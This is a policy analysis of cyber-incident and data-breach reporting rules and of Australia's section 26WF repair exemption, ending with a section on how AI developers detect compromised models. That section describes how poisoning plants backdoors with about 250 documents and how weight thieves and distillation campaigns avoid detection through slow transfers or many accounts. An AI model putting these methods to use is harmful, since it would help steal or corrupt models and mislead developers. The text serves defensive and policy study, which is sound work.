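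Suppose a cloud company that also develops AI models finds an intruder in the system that stores its model weights at 9 a.m. on Monday. A 2024 EU regulation that applies NIS2 to cloud providers and similar firms treats an incident as significant if it has caused, or is capable of causing, the theft of the company's trade secrets. Model weights would probably qualify, so the company would have to send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, even if it did not know whether the intruder had copied anything. By 9 a.m. on Thursday, it would have to give an initial assessment of the severity and report any traces of the intrusion it had found. It could wait until the final report to explain how the intruder got in and perhaps to say whether the weights were stolen.

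This avoids much of the difficulty the Australian data breach scheme had with Medlab, whose duty to report depended on whether it believed someone had taken data. It does so mainly by using the word "capable". Staged reporting makes that wording tolerable, since a company can correct its first notice two days later.

### When hours are justified and when weeks are

A deadline of hours makes sense only if the recipient can act on the report that quickly. CISA plans to use reports under CIRCIA to send help to victims, look for patterns across sectors and warn other organisations, according to Hunton. Its redesigned voluntary reporting form, released on 9 November 2026, describes attacks using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, so that analysts can link incidents that look unrelated. If a legislature sets a 24-hour deadline but doesn't fund enough staff to read reports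 promptly, including at weekends, organisations bear the burden of fast reporting for little benefit.

Deadlines also depend on how fast harm spreads. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a first report of an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours, because every customer with the same product is exposed. Banks depend on each other for payments, so a failure at one can reach others the same day. Stolen personal data usually causes harm more slowly, as criminals sell the records and try them out over months. Stolen model weights don't fit neatly into either group. A thief can pass on a copy within hours, and reporting the theft can't undo that, but a fast report could still help other developers, since the same attacker may already be inside their networks.

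Early facts also have to be reliable enough for how the recipient will use them. A CSIRT can work with a suspicion because its staff know that first reports are often wrong. False alarms do more damage in letters to patients, which is a good reason for HIPAA to allow hospitals up to 60 days to send those letters, but a much weaker reason to allow them as long to tell the government.

The 24-hour limit for reporting ransom payments under CIRCIA fits the same reasoning. A company knows that it has paid, so a longer deadline wouldn't make the report more accurate, and investigators have a better chance of tracing the money if they start soon after the payment. By contrast, the final report on a vulnerability under the Cyber Resilience Act isn't due until 14 days after a fix is available. If details of an unrepaired flaw leaked, they would be valuable to attackers.

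### Evidence on short deadlines

There is good evidence that notification laws have some effect, but very little on how the length of the deadline changes it. In the best-known study, from 2011, Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used the fact that US states had adopted breach laws in different years. They compared identity theft reported to the Federal Trade Commission before and after each law, with other states as a control, and found that the laws cut identity theft from data breaches by 6.1% on average. Most of those laws then required notice without unreasonable delay rather than within a fixed number of days, so the result supports having a duty to notify but is little evidence on whether 24 hours is better than 30 days.

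British breach reports from before the GDPR took effect in May 2018 give a rough picture of reporting without a short deadline. Most British companies then had no general legal duty to report a breach. The security firm Redscan obtained records of 182 breaches that companies had reported to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, in the year before the change. The companies took an average of 21 days to report a breach after discovering it. Even with that much time, 93% of them did not specify the breach's impact or did not know it. The sample was small, and Redscan sells security services.

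A short deadline also caused problems. In September 2018 James Dipple-Johnstone, then the ICO's deputy commissioner, said that its breach line was receiving about 500 calls a week. In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to the ICO's staff that the breach did not need reporting. Other reports were incomplete, and he complained that some callers' lawyers had authorised them to say only that a breach had affected many customers. Some companies also believed that only working hours counted towards the 72 hours. These were the first months of a new regime, so the share of needless calls may have fallen since, and a needless call does little harm.

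A fixed deadline makes late reporting easy to punish. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the travel site Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late. The authority didn't need to show that the delay had harmed anyone or that a careful company would have moved faster.

Critics of CIRCIA expect the same problem on a larger scale. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes industry's fear that the draft definition of a reportable incident would overwhelm CISA with low-impact cases. The remedy would be a higher harm threshold, like Australia's, rather than a longer deadline, because companies would report just as many trivial incidents if they had a week.

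### Duplicate reports and the burden on responders

Critics of short deadlines usually object that reporting takes people away from stopping the attack. When India announced its six-hour rule, a group of international industry associations asked for 72 hours instead, arguing that companies would have to report while they should still be working out what had happened.

Short first notices answer much of the complaint that reporting takes people away from handling the incident. Under Recital 102 of NIS2, member states should ensure that reporting doesn't divert resources in this way, and the early warning contains so little that a manager or lawyer can write it in a few minutes without an engineer's help. The US banking rule prescribes no form, so a bank can report by phone or email. The 72-hour notification is more of a burden, because only the people investigating the attack can say how severe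 it is or supply the indicators of compromise, and they may still be trying to remove the intruder. A drafter could reduce that burden by asking at 72 hours only for what the investigators have already written down.

Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* finds, from experience with other federal duties, that reporting disrupts companies least when they have built it into their response plans well before an attack. CISA expected its 2024 proposal to cost industry about $1.4 billion over eleven years and to produce some 210,000 reports, or roughly $6,700 per report. That average includes what every covered company would spend on reading the rule and keeping records, so the report itself would cost less.

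The complaint is much stronger when several laws apply at once. A 2023 federal review counted 45 incident reporting requirements in force in the United States, run by 22 agencies. In Europe, a cloud company whose downloadable software comes under attack may have to file separate early warnings under NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act within 24 hours, and a GDPR notice within 72. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* describes these regimes as requiring similar but not identical information, on different templates and timelines. Slight differences are particularly wasteful because someone has to check each form separately to keep the answers consistent.

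FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), an industry appeal to EU governments, makes a narrower version of the argument that reporting distracts companies from responding to an incident. It asks for a single place to report breaches, so that companies can concentrate on containment and protecting users instead of filing the same notification repeatedly. Longer deadlines would not solve this problem, because companies would still have to notify the same number of recipients.

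Lawmakers can cut duplicate reporting without weakening any reporting duty. Under the CIRCIA draft, a company would not have to report to CISA if it had already reported to another federal agency that has signed an information-sharing agreement with CISA, according to National Law Review. In the EU, the group of national authorities that coordinates NIS2 adopted common reporting templates on 26 May 2026, according to *The NIS 2 Directive*. Shared templates let a company prepare one set of answers, even if it must still send them to several places.

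### The EU's plan for a longer GDPR deadline and a single entry point

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. It included the 96-hour GDPR deadline and high-risk threshold that the Council backed in October 2026. The EDPB would also draw up a common template for breach notices, according to Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus*.

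The regulators who receive these notices support both the longer deadline and the higher threshold. EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* summarises a February 2026 joint opinion by the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. They expect the changes to greatly reduce the burden on companies without reducing protection for individuals. This is plausible for the longer deadline. A company that becomes aware of a breach at 5 p.m. on a Friday now has until 5 p.m. on Monday to report it, and the proposal would give it two working days instead of one.

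The higher threshold is harder to accept fully. It would match the existing threshold for telling individuals about a breach, as Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act* points out. At present, the authority also hears about breaches that a company considers moderately risky, and can disagree with the company's assessment. Under the proposal, it would usually not learn of these breaches. This would matter most when companies are likely to misjudge the risk, as is probably the case with tampering with an AI model's training data.

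The Commission also proposed a single entry point, an online platform run by ENISA through which a company could send one report to all the authorities that need it. The platform would take reports required under the GDPR, NIS2, DORA and EU laws on electronic identification and the resilience of critical services. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* also lists the Cyber Resilience Act. Conventus Law reports that companies could retrieve their earlier submissions, that a pilot phase would come before the launch, and that the platform should save money and reduce underreporting.

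Companies using a shared platform would still face different deadlines. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the proposal changes only how reports reach the authorities and leaves the NIS2 thresholds, stages and time limits as they are. A company covered by both NIS2 and the GDPR would still have to send an early warning within 24 hours and a notification within 72, and would then have a separate GDPR deadline at 96 hours. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which represents technology companies, wants the final law to align the timelines and extend the platform to the AI Act. Without that extension, an AI developer might have to use a separate channel to report a security breach that also counted as a serious incident under the AI Act.

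Member states have been wary of the central ENISA platform. In March 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden circulated a joint paper on it, *Non paper* (Council of the EU, 2026), which the Dutch government's website presents as a statement of concerns. The Council's position of 21 October replaced the platform with a national entry point in each member state, supported by an EU-level information point and arrangements for cross-border incidents, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The software industry group BSA had already argued that a national approach would do little for companies operating across borders. The objection is reasonable, because although a company operating in one country could file once, a company operating in ten might still have to use several portals, depending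 on how the cross-border arrangements work.

The European Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Parliament had not adopted its position by 24 November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Until Parliament and the Council agree, companies must still report to each authority separately, unless their country already offers a shared portal.

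## When action taken in time removes the duty to notify

Under section 26WF of Australia's Privacy Act, a company that repairs a breach in time to make serious harm unlikely doesn't have to report it. Laws in New South Wales, Europe and North America also take account of quick repair, or of protection such as encryption, but several of them still require the organisation to tell the regulator or keep a record, while section 26WF requires neither. The company decides for itself whether it qualifies, and often nobody outside it learns of the breach.

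### The elements of section 26WF

Under section 26WF(1) of the *Privacy Act 1988*, an organisation does not have to notify the Commissioner or individuals of unauthorised access to or disclosure of personal information if it meets two conditions. It must act on the access or disclosure before any of the people concerned suffers serious harm, and a reasonable person would conclude that, as a result, serious harm to any of them is unlikely. The law then treats the incident as never having been an eligible data breach. This also applies to any other organisation that holds the same record, such as a cloud provider.

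The Act doesn't define "action". The Australian Parliament's explanatory memorandum gives the example of a bank that learns that outsiders have seen customers' account details and freezes the accounts before any fraud takes place. The action has to be the reason harm is unlikely, so a company can't qualify merely by investigating the breach, or by fixing a flaw after a thief has taken the data. If serious harm was unlikely from the start, the company doesn't need section 26WF, because the breach was never eligible.

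Section 26WF sets no number of days, but the company must act before serious harm occurs. Action after three weeks may still be in time, but resetting customers' passwords within an hour is too late if a thief has already emptied someone's account. Companies often can't see the harm, however. OAIC's *Notifiable data breaches report January to June 2024* (2024) describes an employee who looked up the contact details of a spouse and relatives in a client database. The employer decided that serious harm was unlikely, partly because nobody had complained. The regulator considered the lack of complaints irrelevant because the relatives didn't know about the breach. The employer told them only after the regulator announced that it intended to order notification.

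The "reasonable person" is someone in the organisation's position who is properly informed, including by any inquiries the organisation should have made. An honest but careless belief that the danger has passed is therefore not enough. "Likely" means more probable than not, so, read literally, the exemption would cover a company that cut the chance of serious harm from 80% to 40%.

A large breach is less likely to qualify for the exemption, because the company has to consider harm to any of the people affected. Suppose that after the company has acted, each person still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm, independently of the others. With 100 people, the chance that at least one of them is seriously harmed is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. With 1,000 people, it is about 63%, and the company has to report. The OAIC gives no figures, but advises that it may be prudent to assume that a breach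 affecting a very large number of people will seriously harm at least one of them.

### Lost information and partial protection

The condition for lost information is stricter. Under section 26WF(3), the organisation must act before anyone gains unauthorised access to the information, and the action must prevent that access, not just make it unlikely. In an example from the OAIC, an employee leaves a smartphone on public transport and, on reaching the office, asks the IT staff to erase it remotely. Because of the phone's security, the IT staff are confident that nobody could have read its contents in the meantime.

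An organisation may have to rely on someone's word when deciding whether it acted in time. Parliament of Australia gives the example of papers left in a taxi, where the driver denies having read them. If the organisation finds the driver credible, it may conclude that it recovered the papers in time. But the exemption under section 26WF(3) depends on what actually happened, so it never applied if the driver was lying. If someone has already read the lost information, the organisation can rely on section 26WF(4), which applies the ordinary test of whether it has made serious harm unlikely.

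Sometimes an organisation can protect only some of the people affected. Suppose an intruder copies the login details of 10,000 customers of an online shop and steals money through 300 of the accounts before the shop resets every password. If those losses amount to serious harm, the shop must report the breach to the Commissioner and notify the 300. Under section 26WF(2), it doesn't have to notify the other 9,700 if the reset has made serious harm to them unlikely. The shop may find this hard to show, because many of those customers probably use the same password elsewhere.

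Read literally, section 26WF(2) can produce an odd result. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the company has to tell the Commissioner because serious harm to somebody was likely. But serious harm to any particular person was very unlikely, so if the company's own action had reduced the risk to that level, it would not have to warn any of them.

### The reasons for the exemption

The Parliament of Australia explains that a notice cannot reduce harm the organisation has already averted, and that organisations have an interest in resolving incidents on their own initiative where they can. Avoiding needless warnings also limits notification fatigue, the concern that led Parliament to exclude minor breaches from the scheme.

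The exemption should also encourage a fast response, since a bank that quickly freezes its customers' accounts can avoid sending them all an embarrassing letter. The memorandum doesn't give this as a reason, although the OAIC says the scheme gives organisations an opportunity to deal with a breach promptly. It is unclear how much the incentive adds, since most companies already want to stop a thief from using their customers' data.

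The memorandum describes a narrower exemption than the one Parliament enacted. Under the memorandum's description, the exemption can apply only where the organisation has made sure that harm "cannot arise", but the Act requires only that harm be unlikely. The company that reduced the risk to 40% would satisfy the Act but fall far short of the memorandum's description.

These reasons are much weaker for the regulator, who doesn't suffer from notification fatigue in the same way and might notice, for example, that one contractor keeps sending files to the wrong address. The exemption does save organisations from filing a notice, but writing a few lines about a breach they have already dealt with would take little work.

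### A misdirected file and a stolen one

In one of the OAIC's examples, the exemption works as intended. A company that manages workers' compensation claims mistakenly emails a file about 200 employees of one client to another client. The file contains their names, addresses, dates of birth and injury details. An employee of the second client opens it. The claims company notices the error and asks the second client to delete the email. The client confirms in writing that it has deleted every copy, and the employee who opened the file promises not to reveal its contents.

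The claims company took action before anyone came to harm, by contacting the client and getting it to delete the file. A reasonable person would probably accept the client's assurance, because the client has no use for the file, has put its promise in writing and has a contract with the company. The company therefore doesn't have to notify the 200 employees or the Commissioner.

Whether prompt action removes the duty to notify can depend on who received the data. In another of the OAIC's examples, an accountant accidentally emails a spreadsheet of former clients' tax file numbers to everyone in his address book. He asks them all to delete it, but he still notifies the Commissioner and publishes a notice, because he can't be sure that every recipient will comply and a single dishonest one could commit identity fraud.

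OAIC's 2024 report describes a company that paid a ransom after an attacker copied a large volume of personal information. The company notified the people affected, but told the regulator that it didn't believe an eligible data breach had occurred, because it had paid and received the attacker's assurance that the data would be destroyed.

The company acted by paying the ransom, and may well have done so before anyone suffered serious harm. In the regulator's view, the payment still failed the test because a reasonable person would be unlikely to trust someone who had stolen the data and threatened to publish it. Deletion is also almost impossible to verify, since a thief can make a second copy in seconds and the victim can't search the thief's computers. A promise to delete stolen model weights would be just as hard to verify. The OAIC reported that more organisations were relying on their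 own view of an attacker's motives, and that some had accepted promises of deletion after paying a ransom.

### Telling the regulator but not the individuals

New South Wales has a version of the exemption for its public agencies that lifts only the duty to tell individuals. The *Privacy and Personal Information Protection Amendment Act 2022* introduced it as section 59U, with almost the same conditions as section 26WF. But the incident remains an eligible data breach, so the head of the agency must still notify the state's Privacy Commissioner immediately after deciding that one has occurred. Once the agency decides that the exemption applies, it must send the Commissioner any required information missing from the first notice. It must also record the breach in an internal register, with the steps it took to reduce the harm.

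In March 2026, the state's regulator published a consultation draft of guidance on the exemption. Information and Privacy Commission NSW's *Guidelines on the exemption under section 59U* (2026) would limit the exemption to exceptional circumstances. An agency could not use it once the breach had had any impact, and could rarely use it if the media or an affected person had discovered the breach first. Paying to replace someone's identity documents wouldn't count, because that repairs harm after it has happened. The agency would also have to consider each affected person separately. An email that may be harmless in an unrelated government office may be dangerous if it reaches the spouse of the person it concerns and there is a history of family violence, and the agency could rely less on the spouse's promise to delete it.

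Under the New South Wales scheme, an agency's duty to notify the Commissioner begins when it decides that serious harm is likely. The draft guidance lists the agency's own efforts to reduce the risk among the factors in that decision. An agency that repairs the damage before it finishes its assessment could therefore conclude that no eligible breach occurred, and notify nobody. If it made the same repair a day after the decision, it would already have notified the Commissioner. A drafter could avoid this gap by requiring the organisation to assess the breach as it stood before any repair.

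The GDPR similarly has different rules for notifying individuals and the regulator. Under Article 34(3)(b), an organisation doesn't have to tell individuals about a breach if it has since taken measures which ensure that the high risk to them is no longer likely to materialise, for example by catching an intruder before the data could be used. The regulator can review that judgement and order the organisation to notify people. Article 33(1), on reports to the regulator, has no separate exemption for breaches that have been repaired. A breach may fall below even that article's low harm threshold if a trusted recipient has deleted the file, but the organisation still has to report one that leaves a modest risk after repair.

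European organisations also risk little by reporting first and repairing afterwards. In an EDPB example, a company reports a lost USB key and later finds it misfiled in its own offices. The company can update its report, and there is no penalty for reporting something that turns out not to be a breach.

The Digital Omnibus would weaken this distinction by applying the same high-risk threshold to both notices. A company that had reduced the risk from a serious breach to a moderate level within the reporting period could then argue that it owed neither notice. This would bring the GDPR closer to section 26WF, although European companies would still have to record the breach.

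### Repair as one factor in a risk assessment

The US medical privacy law, HIPAA, treats repair as one consideration among several. The Department of Health and Human Services presumes that any use or disclosure of medical information that its privacy rules don't permit is a breach, apart from a few narrow exceptions. A hospital can rebut the presumption by showing a low probability that someone has compromised the information. It must consider at least four factors:

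- the nature and extent of the information, including how easily someone could identify the patients
- who used the information or received it
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the hospital has reduced the risk.

If a hospital faxes a patient's test results to the wrong doctor's office, the recipient has its own duty of confidentiality and can confirm that it has shredded the fax. All four factors are then relevant, and the hospital might reasonably conclude that it doesn't have to notify the patient. If the hospital sends the results to a stranger who won't answer the phone, it has reduced the risk very little. The hospital bears the burden of proof and must document its assessment and keep the record for six years.

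Until 2013, HIPAA required notice only where the breach posed a significant risk of financial, reputational or other harm. The US Department of Health and Human Services replaced that test because it considered the test too subjective and feared that organisations were setting the bar for notification too high. The current test leaves less room for wishful thinking because it relies on facts such as whether someone opened a file, which is usually easier to establish than whether a patient will eventually be harmed.

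Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, requires a company to notify both the Privacy Commissioner and the affected individuals if a breach creates a "real risk of significant harm". The company must consider how sensitive the information is and how likely someone is to misuse it. Recovering a lost file can bring the risk below the threshold and remove both duties. But since November 2018 the company has had to keep a record of every breach, however minor, for at least 24 months and give it to the Commissioner on request. The record must contain enough information for the Commissioner to check whether the company should have reported the breach.

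### Protection that was already in place

Encrypting data before a breach can remove the duty to notify, just as a quick repair afterwards can, because a thief without the key cannot read the data. California's breach law applies to unencrypted personal information, and to encrypted information only if the thief has probably also obtained the means to read it. Most other states have a similar safe harbour, a provision that removes the duty to notify if an organisation meets a set condition. GDPR Article 34(3)(a) likewise removes the duty to tell individuals if the organisation had already made the data unintelligible to outsiders.

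Australia has no separate safe harbour for encryption. An organisation considers encryption when deciding whether serious harm is likely, before section 26WF becomes relevant. In one of the OAIC's examples, an insurance company discovers that an overseas hacker obtained 500 customer records more than a year earlier. The insurer did not act quickly, but strong encryption protected the payment card numbers. It decides that serious harm is unlikely and that it has no duty to notify, but it writes to the customers anyway.

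Protection in place before a breach is usually a better basis for an exemption than action taken after one. An investigator can check which encryption method the company used and where it kept the key, without relying on the honesty of the person who has the data. The incentive is also better, because a company can earn the exemption only by investing in security before it knows whether anyone will attack.

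The EDPB warns that an organisation may have to notify after all if it later discovers that someone has obtained the encryption key or that the encryption software has a flaw. Encryption also doesn't prevent data from being lost. If a company loses its only copy of an encrypted file, nobody can misuse the contents, but the people who depended on the file may suffer, and the company may have to report the loss.

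The rules compare as follows.

| Provision | What can lift a duty to notify | Does the regulator still hear? | Record required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, section 26WF | Action that makes serious harm unlikely | Only if the action leaves some people at risk | None specified; the OAIC recommends one |
| New South Wales, section 59U | Action that makes serious harm unlikely | Yes | Every eligible breach |
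| GDPR, Article 34(3)(b) | Later measures that make a high risk unlikely to materialise | Yes, unless no real risk remains | Every breach |
| HIPAA | Low probability that someone has compromised the data | No | The assessment, for six years |
| Canada | No real risk of significant harm | No | Every breach, for 24 months |
| Most US state laws | Encryption, if the key is safe | Generally no | Varies |

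### When companies judge their own case

The main weakness of section 26WF is that the organisation with most to gain from the exemption also decides whether it applies. The statistics on reported breaches can't show how often companies wrongly excuse themselves, but the regulator's complaints suggest it isn't rare. iTnews' *Australian businesses stop reporting ransomware attacks over exfiltration doubts* concerns companies that did not report attacks because they were unsure whether anyone had taken data. This is a different reason for not reporting than having repaired the damage, but in both cases the company resolves doubt in its own favour.

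Uber, the ride-hailing company, went much further. In November 2016, two hackers told its chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, that they had obtained a large amount of its data. They had copied records of about 57 million passengers and drivers, including some 600,000 driver's licence numbers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber's security after an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to the agency ten days before.

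Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers who report security flaws. In return, the hackers signed non-disclosure agreements that falsely stated they had not taken or stored any data. Uber worked out who they were in January 2017 and had them sign again in their real names. It did not tell the FTC or the drivers. The public learned of the breach in November 2017, after a new chief executive ordered an investigation.

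In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. Uber had separately paid $148 million to settle claims by the US states over its failure to notify. Sullivan did not rely on an exemption like section 26WF, but Uber could have made a tempting argument under one, because it had identified the hackers, obtained signed promises from them and seen no sign that anyone had misused the data.

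The two hackers who breached Uber also broke into Lynda.com, an online training company owned by LinkedIn, and tried to extort money from it. Uber's data may have been safe by then, but an early report might have helped investigators find the hackers sooner. An exemption based only on harm to the people whose data was stolen leaves out the attacker's next victims.

The PowerSchool breach shows how little a promise to delete stolen data is worth. PowerSchool, an American company whose software schools use for student records, discovered on 28 December 2024 that an intruder had copied data on probably tens of millions of students and teachers. It paid a ransom and received a video that appeared to show the intruder deleting the data, but the video could not show that no other copies existed. In early May 2025, several school districts in the United States and Canada received new extortion demands,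 with samples that matched the stolen data.

Despite the payment, PowerSchool told its customers about the breach on 7 January, ten days after discovering it, which let families take precautions. If the law had let it treat the payment and the video as a successful repair, schools and families might have first heard of the breach four months later, from the criminals.

### Safeguards against misuse

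A legislature can keep the exemption and still make it harder to abuse. The simplest safeguard is to require written reasons at the time of the decision, so that a company can't invent them later when a regulator asks for them. Under Florida's strict version, a company that decides not to notify individuals because a breach is unlikely to cause identity theft or financial harm must first investigate and consult law enforcement. It must then put its decision in writing, keep it for five years and send it to the state within 30 days, which discourages companies from relying on weak reasons such as a hacker's promise.

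Australia relies more on good practice. The OAIC recommends that organisations document their assessments, and a company without records would struggle to defend itself. Under section 26WU, the Commissioner can demand documents about a suspected breach, including from third parties such as a security contractor. But this power, like the power to order notification, is useful only if the Commissioner has heard of the breach. Canada's duty to record every breach helps somewhat more, because the Commissioner there can inspect a company's records without suspecting a particular incident. Even so, an inspection may come long after the people affected could have protected themselves.

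A short notice to the regulator whenever an organisation uses the exemption would solve much of this problem. The draft guidance from the Information and Privacy Commission NSW shows what the notice could contain: how many people are affected, what harm the agency expected, what it did, and why it believes this was enough. The regulator doesn't have to approve each decision, but agencies have a reason to be careful if they know it can examine the doubtful ones.

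Who makes the decision also matters. When attackers encrypted Medlab's files in 2022, the IT team leader who first took charge had no training in responding to a cyberattack, according to JWS (2025), an Australian law firm. The New South Wales draft would require anyone who decides on behalf of an agency's head to have relevant skills and enough seniority to justify it. A rule could also bar people who share responsibility for the breach from making the decision. New South Wales already bars them from assessing breaches, but this does not apply to the agency head who makes the final decision.

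When the evidence is incomplete, the OAIC expects companies to presume that an eligible breach has occurred, as quoted in iTnews' *Australian authorities tire of excuses, delays on data breach disclosure*. The same presumption would suit the exemption, so a company that can't establish that its action worked should have to notify. This would exclude most thefts by strangers and leave the exemption mainly for cases like the misdirected email, where someone reliable can confirm what happened to the data.

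Finally, the law should cover repairs that turn out to have failed. Section 26WF doesn't mention them, although new evidence could give the organisation fresh grounds for suspicion and start another 30-day assessment. A clearer rule would require the organisation to notify promptly, without a second assessment period. Under that rule, a company in PowerSchool's position that had not given notice in January would have to do so as soon as the samples in the new demands matched its stolen data.

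## How long it takes to discover that a model has been compromised

Assessment periods and repair exemptions are designed for organisations that discover a compromise while they can still act on it. Whether an AI developer discovers one in time depends on the kind of compromise. A developer may notice the theft of its model's weights within minutes if an unusually large transfer sets off an alarm, but a backdoor can stay hidden for as long as the model is in use.

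### Ordinary intrusions

The best available baseline is the time attackers spend inside ordinary computer networks before anyone notices them. Mandiant, an incident response company owned by Google, calculates this each year from its own investigations. According to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the median for 2025 was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024, and the median for espionage cases was 122 days.

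These figures probably understate how long discovery takes, because Mandiant can measure only intrusions that somebody eventually discovered. They also include ransomware attacks, in which the attackers have to announce themselves to get paid. The attackers told the victim in 44% of ransomware cases and 14% of all cases. An outsider raised the alarm in another 34% of all cases, and the organisation found the first evidence itself in the remaining 52%.

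An intrusion can go unnoticed until the evidence of it is gone. BRICKSTORM, a malicious program that attackers install on network equipment, went unnoticed for an average of 393 days in the cases Mandiant describes. Organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days, so the records of how the intruder got in are gone by the time they find the program. Kutscher (2026) points out in *M-Trends 2026* that the equipment also has little storage and can't run the usual security software, which often leaves investigators with few traces. Some attackers also wipe the logs. Mandiant warns that an organisation that can't establish what an intruder took may have to assume the worst and disclose that.

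A similar median for AI models would be hard to calculate. Bieringer and colleagues found that most databases of AI incidents rely on media articles rather than reports from the affected organisations.

### Stolen weights

Stealing a copy of a model's weights doesn't change the original file, so the model keeps working, customers notice nothing, and checking the file for changes won't reveal the theft. The evidence is in the records of who read the file and what left the network, so the developer's security staff or the cloud company that hosts the model are most likely to see it.

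The size of a model's weights helps its developer notice a theft. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy it in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the developer limits outbound traffic from the storage system to 100 megabits per second, the same copy takes about 44 hours, and traffic at the limit for that long should set off an alarm. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, reasoning that the size of the weights would make a theft stand out.

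A thief might take only 10 gigabytes a day. This would be harder to tell from normal traffic, but the theft would take 200 days. If the developer found the intruder after 14 days, the thief would have 7% of the weights; after 122 days, the thief would have 61%. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would shorten the theft to 50 days but would make the model somewhat worse. The limit therefore can't prevent a theft, but it forces the thief to stay undetected for much longer.

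Access logs show which account opened the file containing a model's weights and when. But a developer's own servers read the weights every time they start up, and staff routinely send copies to other data centres, so a theft that uses a real employee's account may look like an ordinary transfer.

Developers may also have deleted the relevant logs by the time they discover a compromise. Suppose an intruder enters on 1 January, copies the weights on 10 January, and goes unnoticed until 3 May, 122 days after entering. If the developer keeps logs for 90 days, its oldest records date from early February. It can establish that someone had access to the weights, but probably not whether they made a copy.

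A developer may never see outside evidence that its model has been stolen. The leak of Meta's LLaMA model was obvious because someone posted the model online in March 2023, about a week after Meta had started sharing the weights with approved researchers. A government or competitor that ran a stolen model in private would give the developer no such sign.

### Copying through the public interface

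Copying a model through its public interface means training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. The evidence of unauthorised distillation is in the developer's usage records, mixed in with paying customers' requests.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had run distillation campaigns totalling more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* reported further campaigns by seven Chinese AI companies. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, more than 23 million in the same months to Moonshot, and more than 12 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek. The attributions are Anthropic's own. Alibaba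 did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

Even these volumes are hard to detect when a company spreads them over enough accounts. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 850 per account, which a legitimate business using automated software might well send. In one ten-day period, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. Those requests looked like normal use because they came from people who thought they were talking to Moonshot's model.

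Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing, and tens of thousands of variations of one prompt that all target the same narrow skill. Services that resell access to Claude make these patterns harder to detect by mixing such traffic with requests from unrelated customers. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training, but the campaign still involved more than 13 million exchanges with Claude.

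Some copying leaves no suspicious pattern in the developer's records. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from vendors who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediary services. The requests came from people with no part in the copying. SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software, which may be how Anthropic found out.

### Poisoned training data

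Some tampering is fairly easy to find. Microsoft points out that an attacker can hide malware in a model file so that it runs when someone loads the model, and that ordinary malware scanners are the first line of defence. A developer can also detect changes to a finished model if it has recorded the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes whenever the file does. But a hash won't reveal a backdoor that the model learned in training, because the backdoor was already in the weights when the developer calculated the hash.

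An attacker needs little text to plant a backdoor in a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

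The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which would have meant over 600 times as much poisoned text for that model. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

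The study has important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complicated ones may need more documents. The largest model tested was small by 2026 standards. The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

If the result holds for larger models, inspecting the data by hand is very unlikely to reveal the tampering. The largest training set in the study had 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). If an average document has 1,000 tokens, a reviewer who read 100,000 documents at random would have about a 9% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 malicious documents. The tampering can also be older than the model, because the attacker may have put the documents online long before the developer collected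 them.

### How well detectors find backdoors

The alternative is to examine the trained model, but ordinary performance tests reveal little. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and found that the models' average scores on four standard tests stayed within about 2.5% of those of clean versions. Scores on a test of truthfulness differed by up to 10%, but a developer would need a matching clean model to notice the difference.

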